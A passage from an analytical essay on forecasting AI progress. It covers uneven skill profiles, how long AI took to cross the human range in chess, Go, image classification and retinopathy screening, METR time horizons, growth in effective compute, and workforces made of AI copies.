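A weak skill does more harm when other work has to wait for it. Suppose a project has ten steps and takes a person 100 days. An AI can do nine of the steps, which would take the person 90 days, but the tenth still needs 10 days of human work.

- If the AI is 10 times as fast as the person, the project takes 19 days.
- If it is 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days.
- If it does its nine steps instantly, the project still takes 10 days.

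The project never goes more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes at the nine steps. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* applies a version of it to scientific research. If the AI then learns the tenth step and also does it 100 times as fast as the person, the project takes one day instead of 10.9. A small improvement in the weakest skill can therefore have a large effect. People might experience the arrival of strict AGI as a leap even if every skill had improved steadily.

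Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days instead of the usual estimate of about twelve work-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet an expert still had to deal with them.

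Twelve work-years is about 3,000 working days, so the AI, which finished in two days, was roughly 1,500 times as fast as a person. If people still had to do work that took 1% of the original time, or 30 days, the whole job would take 32 days and the speed-up would fall to about 94 times. AI can therefore greatly change how people work even when a bottleneck rules out full automation.

Morris and colleagues suggest that how uneven an AI's abilities are could affect who loses work. Very uneven systems may complement workers, who stay valuable wherever the AI is weak. More even systems may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic above, in which the person's ten days of work are needed until the AI learns the last step.

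Some steps are slow for reasons unrelated to skill. Researchers running a clinical trial have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that an assembly-line worker cannot move faster than the line, and that AI researchers have to wait for expensive training runs. An AI that was superhuman at everything would face the same delays, so strict AGI might speed up such projects much less than the ten-step example suggests.

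Lacking a human skill also doesn't always hold an AI back, because it may be able to get the same result another way. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* suggests that the first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition than their opponents and made up for it by searching more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players had a weakness that intermediate players later learned to exploit. Before those programs existed, a reasonable person might have listed good intuition among the skills needed to win.

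Coey's *On Jaggedness* distinguishes work in which one success is enough from work in which one failure can be disastrous. An AI that fails to prove a theorem a hundred times and then finds a correct proof has solved the problem. A chatbot that gives good advice to thousands of people but drives one of them into psychosis has done terrible harm. The lowest score is more informative about the chatbot than about the theorem prover, and Coey warns that judging a very jagged system by its worst performance can be misleading.

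### Effects that come before AGI

AI Impacts warns that predictions about what human-level AI will do may come true before any AI meets its strict definition. In the ten-skill model, an effect that requires human-level performance at only the five strongest skills is possible in year 5, five years before strict AGI. An effect that also requires the eighth-strongest skill is not possible until year 8.

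Several proposed milestones are based on effects like these. AISafety.info describes "seed AI", which is good enough at AI programming to start improving itself in a way that could lead to superintelligence. It also describes PASTA, Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. Neither has to be an AGI. An AI that can do either might be poor at comedy or at reading a room, but those weaknesses would not be very reassuring if the work did not require those skills.

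Morris and colleagues also think that AI with strong abilities in certain areas could transform society long before its weakest skills reach the level of AGI. But they expect this to require some minimum of general ability. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but has almost no memory or ability to plan would probably have a limited effect.

AGI, strictly defined, is therefore a late warning sign of danger. One commenter in Grace's reading group said that even a human genius, alone and with few resources, is not very dangerous, while a machine with serious weaknesses might be, and concluded that checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that it is enough to see that AI is on course to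 surpass people at skills of great practical importance, without ranking AIs and people on one scale of intelligence.

The same reasoning can make a short interval between AGI and ASI less alarming. In the model, ASI comes three years after strict AGI, but the AI's strongest skill passes human level just after year 1, so society has almost twelve years before ASI to see superhuman AI, though only in some areas. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk by Toner, argues that forecasters too often skip to the end of a trend and assume that the route does not matter. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and recommends asking in what order the abilities will arrive and how far apart. Whether AI becomes good at research before or after it becomes good at managing people could matter a great deal, and either order is compatible with the same date for AGI.

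## What happened when AI passed through the human range on single tasks

The history of AI on single tasks can show whether a skill keeps improving after it reaches the human level, which a definition of AGI cannot. Computers have passed the best people at chess and Go, and have matched experts at a few practical tasks such as reading eye scans. These cases bear on two of the three claims that make up "smooth transition". They support well the claim that progress does not stall near the human level. The evidence is mixed on the claim that little time passes between AGI and superintelligence, because in many of these cases AI took decades to pass through the human range.

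### Dating the crossings

AI Impacts studied several such tasks, mostly in 2020. For each one, the researchers looked for the dates when a machine first matched a human beginner and when one first matched the best people. They then checked how much machines had improved since.

Chess is the best-documented case because players have Elo ratings based on their results against each other. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates beginner-level machine play to 1957 and superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, so the crossing took about 49 years.

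The first of these dates comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and many people would choose that year as the end date, but winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Evidence for the end date |
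|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A rating above any person's |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Six draws with the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Victory over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Victory over a strong professional |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Fewer errors than one trained person |

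The other dates are less certain than those for chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies partly on a story about IBM's share price, which supposedly rose fifteen points after the company showed Arthur Samuel's draughts program to shareholders in about 1956. This is weak evidence that the program could beat a beginner. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew because of cancer, so Chinook was close to the best human level but may not have passed it.

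Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs to date when AI entered the human range in the video game. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who seems to have ranked 13th on that year's professional circuit. That win puts AlphaStar at a high professional level, although a table in the study labels it superhuman. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more precisely than any human. Korzekwa thought this complaint was mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

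AI crossed the human range fastest on the image task, which also has the weakest human standard. The player sees a picture and makes five guesses at what it shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by asking five people to try it, and their median error rate was 19%. A program called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The expert level came from one trained person with an error rate of 5.1%, which another program narrowly beat in 2015. Nobody trains for years to label pictures as people do for chess, so a true champion might have stayed ahead of AI for longer. The start date also depends on which people are tested, since the best of the five untrained players made fewer mistakes than AlexNet.

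Programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy started much closer to the top of the human range, but still took a long time to cross a small part of it. The disease is eye damage caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from images of the back of the eye. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with the average eye specialist, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes. In 2016, a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, level with a group of eight specialists. Johnson gives the time from just below expert level to slightly above it as about ten years, but the two dates are twenty years apart.

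### Above the best humans

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the human record. Between 1957 and 2006 they gained an average of about 43 Elo points a year. From then until July 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558, they gained about 47 points a year. The early ratings are rough, and the later ones come from a Swedish association that rates computers, so the small difference between the two rates means little.

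Progress in draughts did reach a limit. In 2007 a Canadian team led by Jonathan Schaeffer found a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. A program that plays this way could still get better at exploiting weak players' mistakes, but not at avoiding defeat. This limit comes from the rules of draughts, and the program Chinook had passed nearly every human player thirteen years before Schaeffer's team reached it.

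The Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). That result corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

AI took much longer to get from the best human level to far above it in chess than in Go. Here, "far above" means a lead of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player is expected to score about 91%. If chess programs improved steadily after 2006, they took about eight years to lead the human record by that much. AlphaGo's rating rose by nearly as much in five months. Programs for both games had taken decades to cross the human range, so slow progress through that range does not imply slow progress beyond it.

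Image classification programs continued to improve until at least 2020, but more slowly than before. Some slowing is hard to avoid because scores can't exceed 100%.

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an AI system can match experts in one study while other systems, or the same system in a different clinic, do worse. The best published result therefore shouldn't be treated as the level of all AI. Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists, describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most were no better than the people who normally grade such images.

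These tasks also differ in whether people supply the answers. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who wins, and the October version of AlphaGo trained entirely this way. Researchers mark a retinopathy program against the pooled opinion of several specialists, so it can outperform each specialist but cannot score higher than perfect agreement with the group. If the group is wrong about an image, a program that is right about it loses a point. On such tasks, a plateau near the human level might come from the marking rather than the program.

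### Have crossings become faster?

The crossings in the table get shorter as their start dates get later, from 49 years for chess to three for image classification. Some of this apparent acceleration is unavoidable because AI Impacts made the list in 2020. A crossing that began in 2012 could appear on it only if it took eight years or less, and slower crossings that began recently were unfinished and are missing. *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of handling physical objects, at which AI Impacts judged robots to be still in the fumbling part of the human range.

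More recent results in mathematics are better evidence of acceleration. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that the record rose from 19% to 31% in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the test saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

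Those fourteen months cover only the top of the human range. Most people would score zero on research-level mathematics, so a model that solved 5% of the problems was already far above the typical person. In 2023, GPT-4 earned only four of the ten points for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, whose test goes no further than multivariate calculus. Progress from there to Astra's score took about three and a half years. The two tests are different, but even allowing generously for that, AI passed through the human range much faster in mathematics than in chess.

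When AI reaches the top of one test, we also learn little about how much room is left above it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 problems that no human had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to work alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and write a proof that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

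AI has also solved some famous problems outside this test that no mathematician had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, in May 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, which Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. Such results do not give a success rate because, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture, companies announce their successes and not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance to avoid this bias.

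### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the other well-known record of recent progress. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating those times to an AI's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take the professionals two hours. AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

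Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for a series of models:

- GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT: 30 seconds
- GPT-4 (March 2023): 4 minutes
- o1 (December 2024): 40 minutes
- GPT-5 (August 2025): 3 hours
- Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 12 hours

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 17.4 hours in April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that are hard enough. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

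The trend has probably steepened. In METR's first data set, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which means they slightly more than tripled each year. The article *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of AI companies' computing power.

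The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these results depend on METR's method. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. For example, if METR's human testers were all unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

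The same proportional increase in task length may not always mean the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this easy stretch, but the growth since then falls outside it, so the stretch cannot explain why time horizons have recently grown faster.

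METR's record of how long a task AI can complete is good evidence against a plateau, since that length grew past a working day without slowing down. But we can't use it to measure how long AI takes to cross the human range, because the scale doesn't mark beginner or champion performance. A professional can complete both a two-hour task and a forty-hour task given the time, so no particular length counts as the human level.

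### Tasks without a clear score

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose results a computer can check. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program either runs or fails. Developers can train an AI on such tasks by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding success. This is harder when success takes months to appear or when experts disagree about what counts as success, as they may when judging which research idea to pursue.

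METR tried to cover more of this work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

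The pattern is similar for ordinary work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. GPT-5 had already reached a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks in METR's tests in August 2025. On this rough comparison, performance on real research lagged test performance by about fourteen months.

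The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is growing and that forecasts based on METR's chart therefore exaggerate what AI can do. OpenAI's figures support a lower estimate of current ability, but they are poor evidence for a plateau, since the success rate doubled in seven months.

Even a perfect record on single tasks would not show how hard it is to combine them. The chess program Rybka could not play Go, and the programs that classified images could not diagnose anything. Such a record also includes only skills that AI has already mastered, so it probably underestimates how long the slowest skill will take, and strict AGI cannot arrive until AI masters that skill.

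### From the village idiot to Einstein

Some people expect AI to cross the human range quickly because they think the range is narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, drew a scale of minds on which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, far above a chimpanzee and a mouse. On this view, the gap looks large to us because we usually compare people with other people. Bostrom's talk about the train relies on the same idea.

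AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide, at least when measured by performance. In a 1957 study, the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both comparisons include only people who had already chosen the field, so the gap between an expert and a typical person should be even wider.

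AI Impacts accepts that such gaps may come from training as much as from general ability. Most people are bad at chess because they have hardly played it. Yudkowsky could reply that his scale concerns the brain's design, which is nearly the same in everyone. The two views are compatible, since people with similar brains can perform very differently.

The disagreement that matters for forecasting is whether the similarity of human brains implies that AI will cross the human range quickly. Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that it does not. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because they have a broken part. A mechanic could fix one of these in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in it. A car built from scratch contains none of that work, so a builder whose car has nearly caught up with the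 slowest rocket car may still be far from overtaking the fastest.

Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better mind. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody expected AI to become intelligent soon after it performed as well as a dead person.

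This argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a slow one. If human variation tells us little about engineering, we can't infer much from whether the human range is wide or narrow. AI Impacts reaches the same conclusion, but thinks better knowledge of why people differ could change it. For example, if people became much more intelligent by using more energy to think, that would suggest that making an AI larger would also help a great deal.

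The crossing times are more direct evidence, because they measure how long the engineering took. Yudkowsky's picture implies that AI should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and a short time to cross it. The opposite happened in chess, where the first complete program already played like a beginner and crossing the range took another 49 years. Draughts programs took about five years to reach beginner level and 38 to reach the top. Image classification fits Yudkowsky's picture better, since AI took more than 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to match a trained one.

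One plausible explanation is that a chess beginner has almost no relevant skill, whereas an untrained person looking at an image uses a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If so, Yudkowsky's picture may fit abilities that all healthy people share, such as seeing and understanding speech, better than those that take years of practice. A single image task with a weak human standard is not enough to confirm this.

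### Does a single scale exist?

A claim that the human range is tiny, or that AI has moved a long way past it, assumes that minds can be placed on a scale with meaningful distances. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. Their measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable task μ. V is the agent's expected reward on the task, between 0 and 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical end of this scale "Universal AI".

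*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, rejects ranking minds on a single scale. They largely agree with Legg and Hutter about what to measure, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they deny that anyone can combine the results into one number without making arbitrary choices. A system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and get a very different score under an equally plausible one. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because of its jagged profile.

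Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each task. The weights are still partly arbitrary, because that length depends on the programming language. Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The simplest computable tasks also have little to do with what people want from AI. The measure shows that a single scale is possible in theory, but it cannot settle whether one real system is more intelligent than another.

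How an index weights different tasks already affects the ranking of current models. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's overall index gives Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. An index that gave more weight to software could put Fable first overall.

If an AI is at least as good as people at every task and better at some, it scores higher overall under any weighting that counts all the tasks. A definition of AGI or ASI that covers every task therefore makes sense even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right. The choice of weights matters for systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which includes every AI so far.

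Measuring the distance between levels of ability is harder than ranking them. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. AI has no such scale, because a small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in real ability or almost none. Yudkowsky's drawing has the same weakness, since someone could stretch the space between the village idiot and Einstein without changing the order of anything on it.

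Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking how many years pass between two defined levels, as AI Impacts did. Years are at least a shared unit, although the answer depends on how much money and effort people put into the work.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures. If they are right, superintelligence that is better than people at every task may never arrive. But the prediction does not follow from their case against a single scale. An AI could have a very different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from ours and still be better than any person at its weakest skill.

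## Whether more computing power and more copies carry AI past human level

Chess programs and image classifiers kept improving after they surpassed human performance, but they were narrow, and a general AI might not do the same. There are still reasons to expect it to, even if AI never helped with AI research: computing gets cheaper, companies buy more of it, and anyone with one human-level AI can make copies.

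These reasons support two kinds of superintelligence. One is a better single mind, with ideas no person would have. The other is a larger and faster workforce, whose members are no smarter than a capable person but together get more done than any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues would accept either as ASI, because they count millions of cooperating copies as one system. Someone who pictures superintelligence as a machine that out-thinks Einstein needs evidence for the first kind.

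### Advantages of a mind that runs on computers

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over brains, all of which grow as computers improve:

- Input and output: current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Thinking speed: faster chips shorten a line of reasoning, and more chips let an AI follow many lines at once.
- Memory: an AI can keep far more in mind than a person can, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet.
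- Changing computers: an AI can move to better hardware.
- Exact copying: a copy has everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause it, back it up or restart it.
- Shared experience: copies can exchange complete records of what they saw and did, and identical copies can even pool the signals that adjust them during training.

Copying AIs would spare each new expert years of schooling, as Gubrud argued in 1997. Second Thoughts points out that human teams often get stuck waiting for the one member who understands some part of a project, whereas a team of AIs could copy that member. Copying, tirelessness and better communication might together make AIs several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

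Shared experience is further off. If a thousand copies each spent a day in a new job and pooled what they learned, every copy would have a thousand days of experience. But most current models stop learning when their training ends, so their copies can exchange notes but can't pass on skills. Genewein and colleagues also warn that an AI may not learn to make good decisions just from records of others' decisions.

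Most of these advantages let AI do more work without making it more skilled. A faster copy of an ordinary accountant, for example, would finish the same work sooner but be no better at accounting. Memory is the main exception, because a mathematician who could keep every branch of the subject in mind might see connections that no specialist would.

### Ten times as much effective compute each year

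Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. If a new algorithm does a job with a third of the calculations, the same chips can do three times as much of that work. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year over the past decade, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a fixed result to about a third each year. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives growth in effective compute of 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10.

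The table shows how much effective compute would grow if these rates continued, and what would happen if one of them stopped.

| What keeps growing | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25 times | 1,400 times | 32 billion times |
| All three, rounded down to 10 a year | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5 times | 91 times | 3.4 million times |
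| Chips and spending, with no better algorithms | 3.75 times | 53 times | 550,000 times |
| Spending and algorithms, with no better chips | 7.5 times | 420 times | 560 million times |

With ten-billion-fold growth, companies could run ten billion copies of today's AI for every one they run now, which is more copies than there are people alive. But small errors in the yearly growth factor compound into large ones over ten years. Rounding it from 11.25 down to 10 removes more than two thirds of the ten-year total. Some recent estimates put algorithmic progress at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would make that total about a thousand times larger.

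Spending is the factor most likely to stop growing. If AI companies spent $100 billion on hardware this year, growth of 2.5 times a year would raise their annual spending to about $950 trillion in ten years, several times the output of the world economy. The growth in the top two rows therefore cannot continue for a decade unless AI makes the economy grow explosively. If spending grew for five years and then stayed flat, effective compute would still rise about 330 million times in ten years.

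Energy, chip factories and sites for data centres could run short before money does. Larger systems also spend more of their time moving data between chips, which wastes some of the extra computing power. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI may earn enough to pay for expansion, and that more efficient hardware and algorithms reduce the amount of expansion needed.

If computing costs fell fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even with flat spending. Today's abilities would become cheap, but the best AI could stay expensive, because companies might use the savings to run larger models. The three factors also depend on one another. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments that need computing power, so flat spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

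### Turning computing power into ability

Effective compute measures the inputs to an AI, and nobody knows exactly how much ability those inputs produce. With effective compute growing tenfold each year, ability would grow exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute, but linearly if each tenfold increase adds the same amount. In the linear case, flat spending would slow progress by about 40%. Ability would not plateau in either case, but the time from AGI to ASI could be very different.

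The best evidence that computing power improves a single model comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's errors in predicting text to its size, data and computing power. The errors have fallen smoothly as these three have increased over a wide range. If each tenfold increase in computing power removed a tenth of the remaining error, ten years of computing power growing tenfold every year would leave about 35% of today's error. It is unclear how much better such a model would be at tasks such as inventing a theory in physics.

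Computing power alone is rarely enough. A chess program that tried every possible sequence of moves would play badly on any real computer, so good programs use rules of thumb to ignore most moves. Similar shortcuts make an AI efficient but can also limit how good it gets. Genewein and colleagues conclude that making an individual AI more capable will probably take new ideas as well as more computing power. They also find that extra thinking time helps today's models only up to a point.

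Intelligence might also have a ceiling. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Second Thoughts noted that computers beat people at multiplication by an enormous margin but at chess by a much smaller one. Perhaps the advantage shrinks as problems become more complex and open-ended, and people are already close to the limit. Research mathematics is far more open-ended than chess, so AI's results there in 2026 count against this idea.

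### A workforce of human-level copies

If individual AIs stopped improving at the human level while effective compute kept growing, their owners could still run more copies. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence requires beating 200,000 person-years of expert work in a year or less. An AI that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, over four times as many as a full-time employee. About 46,000 copies, each as good and as fast as a human expert, would work as many hours in a year as 200,000 full-time experts.

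If a company could run 1,000 such copies on the day it built the first, it would pass 46,000 in about 20 months with tenfold annual growth, or in about two and a half years with flat spending. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate in which the number of AI workers grows 25-fold a year, which would shorten the time to about 14 months.

This calculation assumes that the copies are experts, but Genewein and colleagues' AGI only has to match the median human at most tasks, and 46,000 typical adults could not do the work of a physics institute. The calculation also assumes that the owners spend all the new computing power on copies instead of larger models, and that the work can be easily divided among the copies.

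An organisation of AIs might be easier to run than a human one. People can talk to only a few colleagues at a time, so large organisations need layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. But human groups also benefit from bringing different specialists together. It is an open question whether copies of one model can get the same benefit when they have different instructions.

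Extra copies also become less useful when a project doesn't have enough difficult thinking for them all to do. Second Thoughts predicts that a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

### When groups of agents do better than one

Having more agents vote on an answer does not always make the result more accurate. Suppose agents choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of five agents is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a vote among five lowers accuracy to about 32%.

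The Ringelmann effect is the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when more people are pulling. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams of agents, this number keeps rising as the team grows, but in others it reaches a limit beyond which more agents add nothing. A developer can run a small trial to find out which kind of team they have.

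In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) studied identical agents that worked one after another. The teams needed a capable underlying model, and the best number of agents depended on the task. Adding more agents could lower performance because coordination itself caused difficulties, beyond that of reading a long conversation.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites a case in which five agents scored 89% on a set of programming problems because voting corrected individual errors. Such problems do not have a long series of steps in which a mistake in one step spoils the next. The paper calls it an open question when a group of agents beats one strong model with good tools.

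Groups should do best when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If an agent finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one, and a computer could pick it out. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve similarly writes many solutions as computer code, keeps the best tenth, and repeats the process tens of thousands of times (Dong-Ilbo, *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화*, 2025).

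Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results. No single expert works in all those areas, so AlphaEvolve's advantage was its breadth and speed.

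In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) reports that the company has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes. The release is good evidence that AI can provide a large workforce for mathematics. It is weaker evidence that AI can run a hospital or a government, where people depend on one another's work and nobody can check the results automatically.

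### Running out of human writing

Larger models need more data, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Pictures, sound and video would last longer, but people do not produce them fast enough to meet the growing demand either. AI can generate unlimited text, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

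Developers can avoid this if they can identify good output. An AI can spend extra computing on a problem, keep its best answers, and train the next model to produce similar answers without the extra computing. The next model then starts from a higher level. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way without any human games.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics. People had written too few problems for it to practise on in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the team trained another network to translate a million problems into Lean. Many of the translations were imperfect, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, but AlphaProof could still use the checker to find out whether each proof worked. It trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-A Ilbo, and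 for hard problems it generated millions of similar ones to practise on.

In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof spent three days on its problems, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AI developers can also get data from simulations and from agents that act in the world. Genewein and colleagues think that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. Their case is strongest for mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the quality of the output. A shortage would mainly hinder the development of more capable individual models, because running more copies of an existing model requires no new text.

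### Skills missing from current models

Current models are poor at continual learning, which means picking up new skills on the job without losing old ones. Genewein and colleagues also list very long tasks and robust planning among their weaknesses. They report broad agreement that today's standard method is not enough for AGI, but many researchers are trying to extend it, for example with better memory and more practice at making decisions.

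Whether these gaps could cause a plateau after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI requires learning as well as people do, no AI can reach it until someone solves continual learning, so that gap delays AGI but not the step from AGI to ASI. If AGI means human-level performance at most tasks, an AI could qualify without continual learning, and progress might then stall before ASI.

Running more copies of an AI would not supply a skill it lacks, because every copy would lack the same skill. A group of copies can partly make up for this by dividing a long project into pieces short enough for each copy to complete. This is harder when the project depends on experience that one worker builds up over months.

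Some weaknesses may have deeper causes. For example, the text that models learn from does not show how certain its writers should have been, which may be one reason models make things up. Genewein and colleagues note that newer models have improved on such problems, but they cannot rule out that solving some of them will require a very different kind of AI.

### Does learning from people cap AI at the human level?

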